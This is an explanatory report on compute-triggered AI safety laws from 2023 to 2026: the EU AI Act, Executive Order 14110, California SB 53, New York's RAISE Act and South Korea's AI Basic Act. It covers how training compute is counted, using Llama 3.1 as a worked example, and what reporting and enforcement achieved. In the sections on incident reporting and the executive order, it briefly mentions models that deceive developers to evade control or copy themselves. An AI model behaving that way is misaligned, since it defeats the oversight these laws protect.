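# What compute-triggered AI safety laws produced, 2023 to 2026

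## Why training compute became a trigger for legal safety duties

Compute-triggered AI safety laws place duties on an AI developer once it uses more than a set amount of computation to train a model. The first was Executive Order 14110, signed by US President Joe Biden in October 2023, which required companies to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The European Union's AI Act followed in 2024 with a lower threshold of 10^25. South Korea, California and New York have since passed laws that use 10^26.

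These laws are meant to prevent large-scale harm. California and New York both define a "catastrophic risk" as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's or user's control. The EU's term, "systemic risk", is broader and includes harm to public health, fundamental rights and society as a whole.

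### What the number measures

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to improve its predictions on large amounts of data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication.

Training compute is a total number of operations, while chip makers usually quote operations per second, so the two are easy to confuse. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip used for AI training. At its rated speed of 312 trillion operations a second, it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week. Reaching 10^25 FLOP would take about 53,000 such chips running for a week, and reaching 10^26 would take the same chips ten weeks. Real runs take longer because chips rarely work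 at their rated speed. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes how a developer can estimate the total from either the hardware it used or the size of the model.

Lawmakers are interested in training compute because of scaling laws, which describe how a model's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are, tends to fall as training compute increases. Researchers have observed this pattern, and models with lower loss tend to perform better on practical tasks. A more capable model can do more damage if someone misuses it or if it fails, partly because more people come to rely on it.

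Each of those steps holds only approximately. Some abilities appear to jump suddenly as loss falls, and larger models have done worse on a few tasks. The harm a capability causes also depends on who wants to misuse it and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute a "very crude proxy for risk".

### Why lawmakers used it anyway

Training compute became a trigger largely because it can be measured early, which helps a regulator that wants to hear about a dangerous model before its release. Capability tests require a trained model and user numbers require a released one, but a company planning a large training run has to reserve the chips in advance. EU lawmakers relied on this when they set the deadline for notifying the regulator. Providers can know before training ends whether a model will cross the compute threshold, according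 to *Recital 112*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu (a recital is an explanatory note at the head of an EU law). According to the same recital, early notice is particularly important for open-source models because safeguards are harder to add once anyone can download the model.

Compute is also simple to count compared with the alternatives. According to *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), legislators adopted it mainly because it offers an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. A cloud company can check how much computing a customer used without seeing the customer's data or designs. A developer trying to avoid regulation might be able to hold down its model's score on a particular test without weakening the model much, but cutting compute while using the same methods generally produces a weaker model. Over time,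 however, better methods reduce the compute needed for a given ability, which is a problem for any fixed threshold.

A high compute threshold also spares most start-ups and university groups without a separate exemption, because few of them can afford a training run that large. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a 10^25 run costs about $7 million, and for a 10^26 run about $70 million. These figures leave out staff and experiments, and assume that an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $1.80 an hour, which they call rather optimistic. The threshold protects smaller developers less as computing gets cheaper. Heim and Koessler cite an estimate that the amount of computing a dollar buys on machine-learning chips doubles every 2.1 years, which would cut the cost of the $70 million run to $35 million in about that time. California and New York added a revenue test, which does not depend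 on chip prices.

EU lawmakers called compute only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities" in *Recital 111*, as published by the European Commission, and said the threshold should be adjusted over time and supplemented with benchmarks. California's statute requires a similar review, according to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), part of an online archive of AI policy documents. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions. It must favour simple tests that developers can apply before training and outsiders can verify. Those are compute's main strengths, so it will be hard to find a replacement that meets these criteria better.

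Training compute is a poor basis for deciding which safeguards a model needs. Heim and Koessler want it to serve as an "initial filter" that identifies models for scrutiny, with closer tests then determining the precautions. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) takes the same view and warns against basing high-stakes decisions directly on compute thresholds. Other fields use similar filters. The EU's Digital Services Act requires risk assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, although a platform of that size may be harmless.

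### The five laws

The American order relied on the Defense Production Act, a statute for securing supplies needed for national defence. Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations as *EO 14110* (2024), set a threshold of 10^26, to apply until the Secretary of Commerce chose other conditions. It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and separately required reports of large computing clusters. The order is now defunct, according to AGORA's entry for the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* of AI.

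In the EU, a general-purpose model (one that can perform many different tasks) trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute used in training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, it takes roughly 20 months to go from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP.

California's SB 53 has two tiers. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" and must publish basic facts about the model and report critical safety incidents. Only "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, must also publish a safety framework, which is a set of written rules for assessing and limiting severe risks. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, in the State Senate's text, uses the same definitions and much of the same wording, and differs mainly on deadlines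 and registration. The governor signed the act in December 2025 and its final version in March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

South Korea's AI Basic Act covers much more than large models. Compute is one of several criteria it applies to those models, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The science ministry has mostly put off investigations and fines for at least a year, except after serious harm such as loss of life. The ministry sought an "effect identical to a regulatory moratorium", according to its own documents, quoted in an analysis from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

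| Instrument | Compute threshold | Further condition | Main duties | Regulator | Dates in force | Status on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | None | Report training plans, security measures, control of model weights and safety-test results | Commerce Department | Signed 30 October 2023; Commerce had 90 days to require reports | No longer in force |
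| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | None, but a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk | Notify; evaluate the model; assess and mitigate risks; report serious incidents; protect against theft and attack | AI Office of the European Commission | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 | In force; threshold under review |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Publish a report with each new model; report incidents within 15 days. Large developers: publish and follow a safety framework; send risk summaries | Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES); Attorney General brings penalty cases | 1 January 2026 | In force |
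| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Same revenue test | As California, but incidents within 72 hours; large developers also file a disclosure statement | New office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General brings most penalty cases | 1 January 2027 | Signed, not yet in force |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | 10^26 FLOP | State-of-the-art technology and potential broad impact on fundamental rights | Identify, assess, mitigate and manage risks | Ministry of Science and ICT | 22 January 2026 | In force; most investigations and fines deferred |

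### From a crossed threshold to a safer model

A compute threshold makes nobody safer by itself. It is supposed to start a chain:

1. A training run crosses the threshold.
2. The regulator learns of it.
3. The developer, or someone else, assesses the model's risks.
4. The developer improves its safeguards in light of what the assessment found.
5. When something still goes wrong, the developer reports the failure and corrects it.

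Under *Article 52* of the EU AI Act, as published by the European Commission, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the condition for notification or learning that it will. If the Commission discovers a model that no provider reported, it can designate the model itself. *Article 55*, as reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets out the remaining duties, including reporting serious incidents and possible corrective measures.

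Executive Order 14110 mostly served to inform the regulator. Companies had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and describe what they had done in response. Section 4.2 did not set a minimum level of safety for models.

California's SB 53 does not require developers to tell the state that a model has crossed the 10^26 threshold, so officials may first hear of one when its developer publishes the release report. New York will require large developers to file a disclosure statement, and its new office will publish a list of those that have filed. Both states require a large developer to write its own safety framework and follow it. The developer may change the framework as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. How much the laws achieve on safeguards therefore depends heavily on what the developer chose to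 promise.

The duty to report safety incidents is narrow in both states. Three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but only large ones face civil penalties for failing to do so.

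### Four kinds of result

A duty can produce paper, knowledge, enforcement or changed conduct, and evidence of one is weak evidence of the others.

Published documents are the easiest result of these laws to count. But a smaller frontier developer in California can comply fully with the publication rule without publishing anything about danger. It only has to give its web address, a way to contact it, and the model's release date, languages, output types, intended uses and restrictions.

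Knowledge means that a regulator learned something new, which outsiders can seldom see. California exempts incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks from its public records law, and Cal OES does not have to produce its first anonymised incident report until January 2027. New York's equivalent requirement starts a year later. EU law also applies confidentiality rules to what providers submit.

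Enforcement ranges from formal questions to fines. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict their market access and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) noted in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission was questioning the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Such questioning is a use of supervisory power and does not mean the Commission has found that anyone broke the law.

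The laws are meant to change developers' conduct, for example by getting them to test more thoroughly, tighten security or hold back a release. This is also the hardest result to establish, because it requires a comparison with what the company would have done anyway. The California legislature's findings in SB 53 record that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. A framework that appeared on a company's website in 2026 is therefore good evidence that the company complied, but poor evidence that the law changed what it did.

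A company may change its practices to avoid a penalty even if no regulator ever imposes one, or it may pay a penalty and change nothing. California's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is at most 0.2% of a large frontier developer's annual revenue.

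## How to count a model's training compute against the legal line

A developer has to work out its model's training compute to tell whether any of these laws apply. An annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explains how to do this for the EU's law. The guidelines are not legally binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. A provider should estimate the total before the main training run starts. If the estimate is below 10^25 FLOP, the provider should keep tracking the total in case later work pushes it over.

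### Two methods

The first method uses the model's design. For a standard language model, the approximation is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. Making a prediction for each token takes the model about two operations per parameter. The training software then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change, which takes about four more operations per parameter.

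The formula needs adjusting for some designs. "Mixture-of-experts" models use only some of their parameters on each token. *Training Compute Thresholds – Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, says only those parameters should count. The formula also leaves out the computation that relates tokens to one another, which is significant when training texts are very long.

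The second method uses the hardware:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak operations per second × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve. It is well below 100% because chips spend time moving data and waiting for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, so an outsider who knows everything else could still be wrong about the training compute by a factor of three, though a developer can measure utilisation.

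The hardware method includes all the work the chips do, however complicated the training, but it cannot separate out work that does not count toward the legal line. The design method can count each stage separately, but it relies on details that developers often keep secret.

The Commission lets providers use either method, or another, as long as they judge the result accurate to within 30%. A provider could therefore report 8 × 10^24 in good faith for a model that used slightly more than 10^25. Erben and colleagues recommended requiring both methods and taking the geometric mean of the results. In their comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average.

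### Llama 3.1 405B counted both ways

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024 and published enough information to try both methods. Its developers trained it with 405 billion parameters on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to Meta's Llama Team (2024), in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. The first formula gives:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

This matches the total that the Llama Team reported.

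For the hardware method, Meta lists 30.84 million hours of chip time on Nvidia H100s in the model's documentation. NVIDIA gives the H100's peak speed as 989 trillion operations a second in BF16, the 16-bit number format Meta used. Technical notes on the run at aarnphm.pages.dev put utilisation at 38% to 43%. With the lower figure:

(30.84 × 10^6 × 3,600) × (989 × 10^12) × 0.38 ≈ 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP

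The higher figure gives 4.7 × 10^25, so the hardware estimates are 10% to 25% above the design estimate. Some of the gap arises because the first formula is simple. Erben and colleagues got 4.06 × 10^25 from a more detailed calculation. Chip hours lost to failures and restarts may also contribute. On any of these figures, the model's training compute was about four times the EU threshold and less than half the American one.

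The hardware method is easy to get wrong by a factor of two. The H100 can perform 1,979 trillion operations a second with 8-bit numbers, and the notes at aarnphm.pages.dev list nearly the same speed for 16-bit numbers. Using that 16-bit figure would raise the estimate for Llama 3.1 405B to between 8.3 and 9.4 × 10^25 operations, close to the American threshold.

For a model near a threshold, the choice of method could decide whether the law applies. Llama 3.1 70B, a smaller model in the same family, has 70 billion parameters and trained on about 15 trillion tokens, which gives 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Meta also lists 7 million chip hours for it, which at 38% to 43% utilisation gives between 9.5 × 10^24 and 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP, a range that includes the EU line. The second estimate is rough because the utilisation figures are for the larger model.

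At 40% utilisation, a cluster of 100,000 H100s performs about 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so it would reach the 10^25 FLOP line in about three days and the 10^26 line in about 29 days. Switching to 8-bit numbers could roughly halve the time, because the Commission counts every operation equally, whatever its precision. Erben and colleagues say that Elon Musk's company xAI had the first cluster of that size in place in Memphis by July 2024, and that leading training runs usually last two to four months.

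### What goes into the total

Both worked examples mostly cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Developers then train the model further to improve particular skills and behaviour. As a general rule, the Commission says providers should count all computing that contributes to the model's capabilities, with some exceptions.

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications by the developer. New York uses the same definition. Executive Order 14110 referred to the "integer or floating-point operations" used to train a model, without listing which activities counted toward the total.

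| Computing used for | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Generating synthetic training data | Counts unless the data is public | Not mentioned |
| Training other models that the developer merges into this one | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training a larger model whose outputs teach this one | Does not count | Not mentioned |
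| Training a separate model to score this one's outputs | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only teach the developer's staff | Does not count | Not mentioned |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Does not count | Not mentioned |

Synthetic data is training material that an AI model has produced. In the EU, a provider that privately generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten must count the computing for all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because a provider may be unable to tell it from other public material. For a developer near 10^26 operations that generates a lot of private data, it is uncertain whether California also counts the computing used to generate it.

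Experiments get more lenient treatment. When a developer tries a new training technique on a small model and applies the lesson to a big one, the trial's compute does not count. Nor does compute used in a failed experiment to generate synthetic data, if the developer throws the results away. Such an experiment may be hard to distinguish from the 90 rejected samples. Erben and colleagues also favoured leaving out abandoned runs, arguing that they add to general knowledge and not directly to one model's abilities.

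Compute for reinforcement learning is harder to count than compute for ordinary fine-tuning. The model attempts a task many times, each attempt is scored, and the training software adjusts the model to favour the better ones. In the EU, the compute used for the adjustments clearly counts, and the compute used to generate the attempts probably does too, because the attempts are a form of private synthetic data. The EU guidelines do not discuss reinforcement learning by name, however.

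Generating a model's attempts during training can take far more computing than adjusting the model afterwards. For AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, Erben and colleagues report that generating each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, more than 500 times the roughly 10^11 needed to learn from it. The ratio may be very different for a language model. But the later stages of training are no longer always negligible. Erben and colleagues put them at about 20% of the total for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model. For Llama 3.1 405B, they roughly estimate that one such stage, supervised fine-tuning, took only 1% as much computing as pre-training.

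Distillation, in which a smaller model learns from the outputs of a larger one, leaves the biggest gap in the count. Suppose a developer trains a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens, using 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and a private 405-billion-parameter model generates one trillion of those tokens. Generating them takes about two operations per parameter per token, or 8 × 10^23 FLOP. The total is 7.1 × 10^24, still below the EU line. If the larger model generated all 15 trillion tokens, the total would be about 1.8 × 10^25 and the smaller model would exceed the line. In neither case would the developer count the roughly 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP used to train the larger model.

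A practical reason for this exclusion is that nobody can reliably work out how much of the larger model's training improved the smaller one. But a model can therefore gain abilities from one trained with far more compute and stay under the threshold. The Commission can still designate such a model as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models.

Compute from the same provider's later work on a model counts toward the original total. The European Commission treats every version that a provider develops from one large pre-training run as the same model, even if the provider sells it under a new name. A model that starts below 10^25 can therefore cross the line after release.

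### When another firm modifies the model

A company that adapts a model someone else trained is responsible as a provider under EU rules only if its changes significantly alter the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working test is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute.

A third of the compute used to train Llama 3.1 405B is about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP. A company that used more than that to train the model further would become the provider of a new systemic-risk model and would have to notify the Commission. The threshold is a fraction of the original model's training compute because training on a given amount of additional data takes more compute for a larger model.

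If the company does not know the original total and cannot estimate it, the limit for modifying a systemic-risk model is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24. If the company knows that the original model was trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the limit is about 6.7 × 10^25, which is 20 times higher. A developer that keeps its training compute secret can therefore cause other companies that modify its model to come under the law with less compute.

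Few companies are likely to reach either limit. While the guidelines were in draft, the AI Office assumed that no existing modification was large enough to trigger the systemic-risk duties, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. The Commission describes the rule as mainly forward-looking and expects modifications to grow.

Compute may predict the effect of modifying a model less well than it predicts the power of a new one. Erben and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning a small model with about 2% of its original training compute raised its score on a standard mathematics test from 45% to 68%. The experiment covered only one skill in one model, but a firm could make a similar improvement to a dangerous skill without coming near the one-third limit.

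California's definition has no equivalent of the one-third rule. It includes "material" modifications that a developer makes to "a preceding foundation model", but sets no minimum size for them. It could therefore be argued that a company that modestly fine-tunes another firm's 10^26 model has become a frontier developer itself.

### Checking the developer's figure

Meta's openness about Llama 3.1 was unusual. According to Erben and colleagues, developers seldom report training compute and often omit the method when they do. They found that among the companies releasing reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute.

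Outsiders then have to guess the number of tokens, the chip hours or the utilisation. The two methods still usually agree to within a factor of two, according to an earlier estimate that the study cites. An error of that size hardly matters for a model at 5 × 10^26, but a model near 10^26 could fall on either side of the line. Agreement between the methods doesn't guarantee that the result is right, since the same wrong assumption could affect both.

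The regulator starts with the developer's own estimate. In the EU, a provider's notification gives this estimate to two significant figures and explains how the provider calculated it. The AI Office could ask for the inputs and repeat the calculation by the other method. Erben and colleagues suggest treating a mismatch of more than tenfold as evidence that the provider has broken the rules. This test is loose, since the EU and American thresholds themselves differ by a factor of ten. It also cannot catch a developer that supplies false but consistent inputs.

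Better checks need information from someone other than the developer, such as a cloud company's usage records. Electricity records could support a separate estimate. A model that performs surprisingly well for its declared compute might deserve a closer look, though a better training method could also explain its performance. Employees could report that a declared figure is false if the law protected them.

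Cloud records have gaps too. About three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe, and Erben and colleagues think it is unclear whether the EU has the legal authority to demand cloud companies' data. A developer could also split its training between several cloud companies, or own the data centre itself.

The Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #103* explained, before the AI Office's enforcement powers took effect, that they would also let the office demand a provider's technical documentation. This documentation must cover training compute, training time and energy use, which gives officials more to cross-check. The office's power to evaluate models is less useful for determining training compute, because tests measure a finished model's capabilities rather than the number of operations used to train it.

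## Reporting to the US government under Executive Order 14110

Executive Order 14110 was in force from 30 October 2023 to 20 January 2025. In that time the Commerce Department surveyed AI developers once and proposed a rule that would have required them to report every quarter. President Donald Trump revoked the order before the department had finished the rule. Companies answered the survey, but officials have published very little about their answers.

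### What developers had to report

Section 4.2 of *Executive Order 14110* (Federal Register, 2023) told the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing, or showing an intent to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as models trained on broad data, with at least tens of billions of parameters, that performed well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its examples of such tasks were helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to prevent users from accessing those abilities.

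A company can't easily tell whether a planned model will be that capable, so the order relied on its two compute thresholds, 10^26 operations in general and 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Section 4.2 gave no reason for setting the biological threshold a thousand times lower. However, biological models are usually much smaller than language models, so a single threshold of 10^26 would have missed them.

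Companies had to report on three subjects:

- **Training.** They had to describe current and planned training, and how they protected it against sophisticated attackers.
- **Model weights.** These are the parameters a model has learned, and anyone who copies them has the model. Companies had to state who owned and held them, and how they guarded them.
- **Red-team results.** Companies had to report how their models performed in these tests and what they had done to make the models safer.

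The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to write guidance on red-teaming. Until it did, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run for four dangers: biological weapons, software exploits, influence over real or virtual events, and a model's ability to copy itself. This interim rule did not require any tests, so a company that had never checked its model for help with biological weapons had nothing to report on that subject.

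Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster also had to report its existence, location and total computing power, whether or not they trained models. A cluster counted if its machines were in a single data centre, were linked by networking faster than 100 gigabits a second, and had a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster could train a model past the reporting threshold for models in roughly a month.

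The number format also affects whether a cluster reaches the reporting threshold of 10^20 operations a second. Reaching it takes about 101,000 H100 chips with 16-bit numbers, but only about 51,000 with 8-bit numbers. xAI's cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis would fall just short of the threshold at 16-bit and reach almost twice the threshold at 8-bit. The order did not specify a format, though the words "theoretical maximum" favour the faster 8-bit format.

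Section 4.2 also required Commerce to propose rules that would make American cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models. These reports would have given officials a source of information other than the developer.

### The survey of January 2024

The order gave Commerce 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to impose the reporting duty. On 26 January, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop potential dual-use foundation models. BIS gave these details eight months later in its proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024).

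Officials announced the move in vaguer terms at the time. On the day of the survey, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said the administration was preparing to use the Defense Production Act to make companies report, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *White House Announces New Rules Requiring Tech Companies to Inform Government* (2024). Three days later, the White House published a fact sheet, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions* (2024), which listed the actions agencies had completed, including using the act to compel developers of the most powerful systems to report. It did not mention a survey or name a company, but the dates and subject matter fit so closely that it was almost certainly referring to the BIS survey.

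According to the fact sheet, companies "now must share this information". This is evidence that the government had asked for the information, but not that any company had yet provided it.

Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, described a more ambitious purpose for the policy. In remarks carried by the trade magazine Carrier Management (2024), he said the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public" and companies needed "to meet that bar". Section 4.2 set no safety standard that models had to meet before release. Officials could learn from a survey answer that a model had done badly on a test, but they would have needed some other legal power to delay its release.

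Another weakness of the survey was that BIS had to know which companies to ask, so an unfamiliar company training a very large model would not have received the questions.

### The proposed rule of September 2024

BIS proposed to reverse this by making companies contact it first. Under the rule it released on 9 September 2024, any American company or person, and anyone located in the United States, would have had to email BIS if they planned to cross one of the thresholds within six months. Notices would have been due on the 15th of January, April, July and October. A notice sent on 15 April, for example, would have covered plans up to 15 October.

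BIS would then have sent detailed questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer. It would have had 14 days to fill any gaps in its answers and seven days to clarify them. A company with nothing further to report would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop. Companies that had fully answered the January survey would only have had to report changes.

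The reporting schedule would have given officials months of warning about a training run planned well ahead. A run that a company decided on in late April and finished in June could have gone unreported until July. Few companies are likely to organise a run that large so quickly, but the EU's two-week deadline allows less delay in reporting one.

BIS also changed some of the order's technical conditions:

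| | Executive Order 14110 | BIS's proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| Model threshold | 10^26 operations | Same |
| Threshold for biological models | 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Location of a cluster | Single data centre | No such condition |
| Speed of a cluster's network | Over 100 gigabits a second | Over 300 gigabits a second |
| Cluster's computing speed | 10^20 operations a second | Over 10^20, "without sparsity" |
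| Timing | "On an ongoing basis" | Every quarter |
| Subjects | Training, weights and red-team results | The same, plus other information on safety, reliability or national security risks |

Sparsity is a chip feature that skips some of the zeros in a calculation, and chip makers sometimes quote the higher speed it allows. Excluding it removed one way that two companies' totals could differ by a factor of two. BIS removed another by counting a multiplication followed by an addition as two operations. It also defined training to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, a point the order had left open. It did not say whether a developer should add the separate stages together when checking a "training run" against 10^26.

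BIS listed the extra subject in the last row among those that section 4.2 "mandates", but the order includes only the other three. If BIS had finished the rule, it could have used this subject to ask about almost any risk it thought relevant to national security.

In *Commerce Just Proposed the Most Significant Federal AI Regulation to Date*, Charlie Bullock (2024) of the Institute for Law & AI, a research group, wrote that the proposal might be the most significant American AI regulation so far, yet would require little more of developers than an occasional email. This seems to understate the work. BIS expected companies to spend a combined 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It thought at most 15 companies had crossed the thresholds, which works out to about 333 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's time. That is still very little work for a company that can afford a 10^26 run. Companies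 that ignored the rule would have risked civil and criminal penalties, according to the law firm Hinckley Allen.

### What is known about the answers

BIS has not named the companies it surveyed. Soon after Biden signed the order, Bloomberg Law's *Biden’s AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) listed OpenAI, Microsoft and Google as examples of firms that would have to report. BIS probably included them in the survey, but this is a guess, because the article was published before BIS sent it.

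The number of companies is also unknown. BIS estimated in September 2024 that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds for models and clusters. The survey sent out in January also included companies that were only planning a large model, so this estimate is not the number of companies surveyed.

At least some companies replied, because BIS referred in the proposed rule to those that had "completed the survey". That October, the US Department of Commerce (2024) said in a press release, *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI*, that companies had told it about their red-team results, their plans to train powerful models and their large computing clusters. This is the clearest official confirmation that the duty produced information. Commerce did not mention how companies protected their model weights, perhaps only because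 the summary was short. It also did not say whether any company had refused to answer or left questions blank.

Probably no model in public use had clearly passed 10^26 operations by then. BIS wrote that the threshold "currently exceeds all or virtually all models in use", and the low end of its range was zero companies. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest models with published figures, had used less than half that much compute. However, the BIS statement doesn't cover models still in training, and "virtually all" allows for an exception.

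BIS was strangely vague, given that it had sent its survey almost eight months earlier. For the claim about existing models, it cited a public count from April 2024 by the research group Epoch AI. The confidentiality rules may have kept BIS from using the survey answers, even in an aggregate figure, or the answers may not have settled the matter, but the public record doesn't show which.

If no finished model was above the threshold, the red-team results that companies reported must have come from smaller models or unfinished ones. In that case, the survey went beyond what the threshold alone would have required. BIS could do this because it had chosen recipients based on what they were building or planning, as well as what they had already trained.

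The largest gap is in what officials learned from the answers. Alan Estevez, the under secretary in charge of BIS, was expressing a hope for the future rule when he said the proposed reports "would help us understand the capabilities and security" of the most advanced systems, as reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Neither the proposed rule nor the October press release contains a finding about a particular model or an example of a decision that the answers changed. Officials may have learned a great deal, but outsiders cannot check.

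Section 705 of the Defense Production Act forbids publishing the companies' answers to BIS unless the president determines that withholding them is contrary to the national defence. Companies had good reason to want this protection, since a description of how they guard their model weights would help a thief. But BIS could have published totals, such as the number of companies that had tested for help with biological weapons, with much less risk. Revoking the order did not make the answers public, because the confidentiality rule came from the act.

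### The dispute over the Defense Production Act

Critics of the order argued that the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 during the Korean War, had nothing to do with AI safety. At a House hearing in June 2024, the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte told Raimondo that the act was meant for securing munitions in wartime and that AI companies were not part of the defence supply chain. She replied that AI, chips, satellites and drones were the modern equivalents of "tanks and missiles". The exchange appears in the Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Rep. Obernolte Questions Secretary Raimondo on Abuse of the DPA* (2024).

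The foundation, a libertarian-leaning group that opposed the reporting duty, also argued that the act exists to raise production when the country is short of defence goods. It said that there was no shortage of AI models and that the order did nothing to produce more of them. If Commerce needed more powers, the foundation argued, only Congress could grant them.

BIS relied instead on section 705 of the act, which lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. The passages that BIS quoted do not require a war or a shortage, and they define national defence to include homeland security, space and directly related activities. BIS had used this power for industry surveys for many years.

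BIS then had to connect each of its questions to defence. It argued that the government needed to know which American companies could build the most capable models because makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software already used AI. It said the government needed test results because an unreliable model could cause a fatal accident in a weapon or vehicle, and security information because an enemy might disable or manipulate a model the military depended on. It said the government also needed to know about dangerous abilities because an adversary might use a model to develop weapons, which the defence industry would have to counter.

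The case for asking who can build large models is strong, since industrial surveys normally cover this. The argument for asking whether a chatbot helps an amateur make a biological weapon is the weakest, because that question, though important, has little to do with whether American factories and software companies can supply the armed forces. Buchanan didn't help when he presented the policy as a way to protect the public from unsafe products. The plan for quarterly reports with no end date also made the exercise look more like permanent regulation than an industry study.

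Even so, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* (Bullock, 2024), a July 2024 review of the government's existing powers, put the act in the most promising group, along with export controls and consumer protection law. The order ended before any court ruled on the question. The foundation had sued in January 2024, on the day BIS sent its survey, but only to obtain records on why the administration had invoked the act (Americans for Prosperity, *AFP Foundation Files Lawsuit Over President Biden’s AI Overreach*, 2024).

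### The end of the order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148. The US Code notes in Counsel Stack's *Definitions* record the revocation and reproduce another order from 23 January. In it, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under the Biden order, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. Comments on the BIS rule had closed in October, but BIS had not yet issued a final version.

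The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports and the 10^26 threshold that went with it. BIS could still send companies another survey, because it had acted under the Defense Production Act and a 2012 order that delegated the president's authority to Commerce.

### Voluntary testing after the order

Only the voluntary part of the federal effort lasted. In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, a new body within NIST, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It planned to work with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. By the end of October the institute had finished testing one new model before release. Because the companies joined voluntarily, the arrangement did not depend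 on the Defense Production Act or on any compute threshold.

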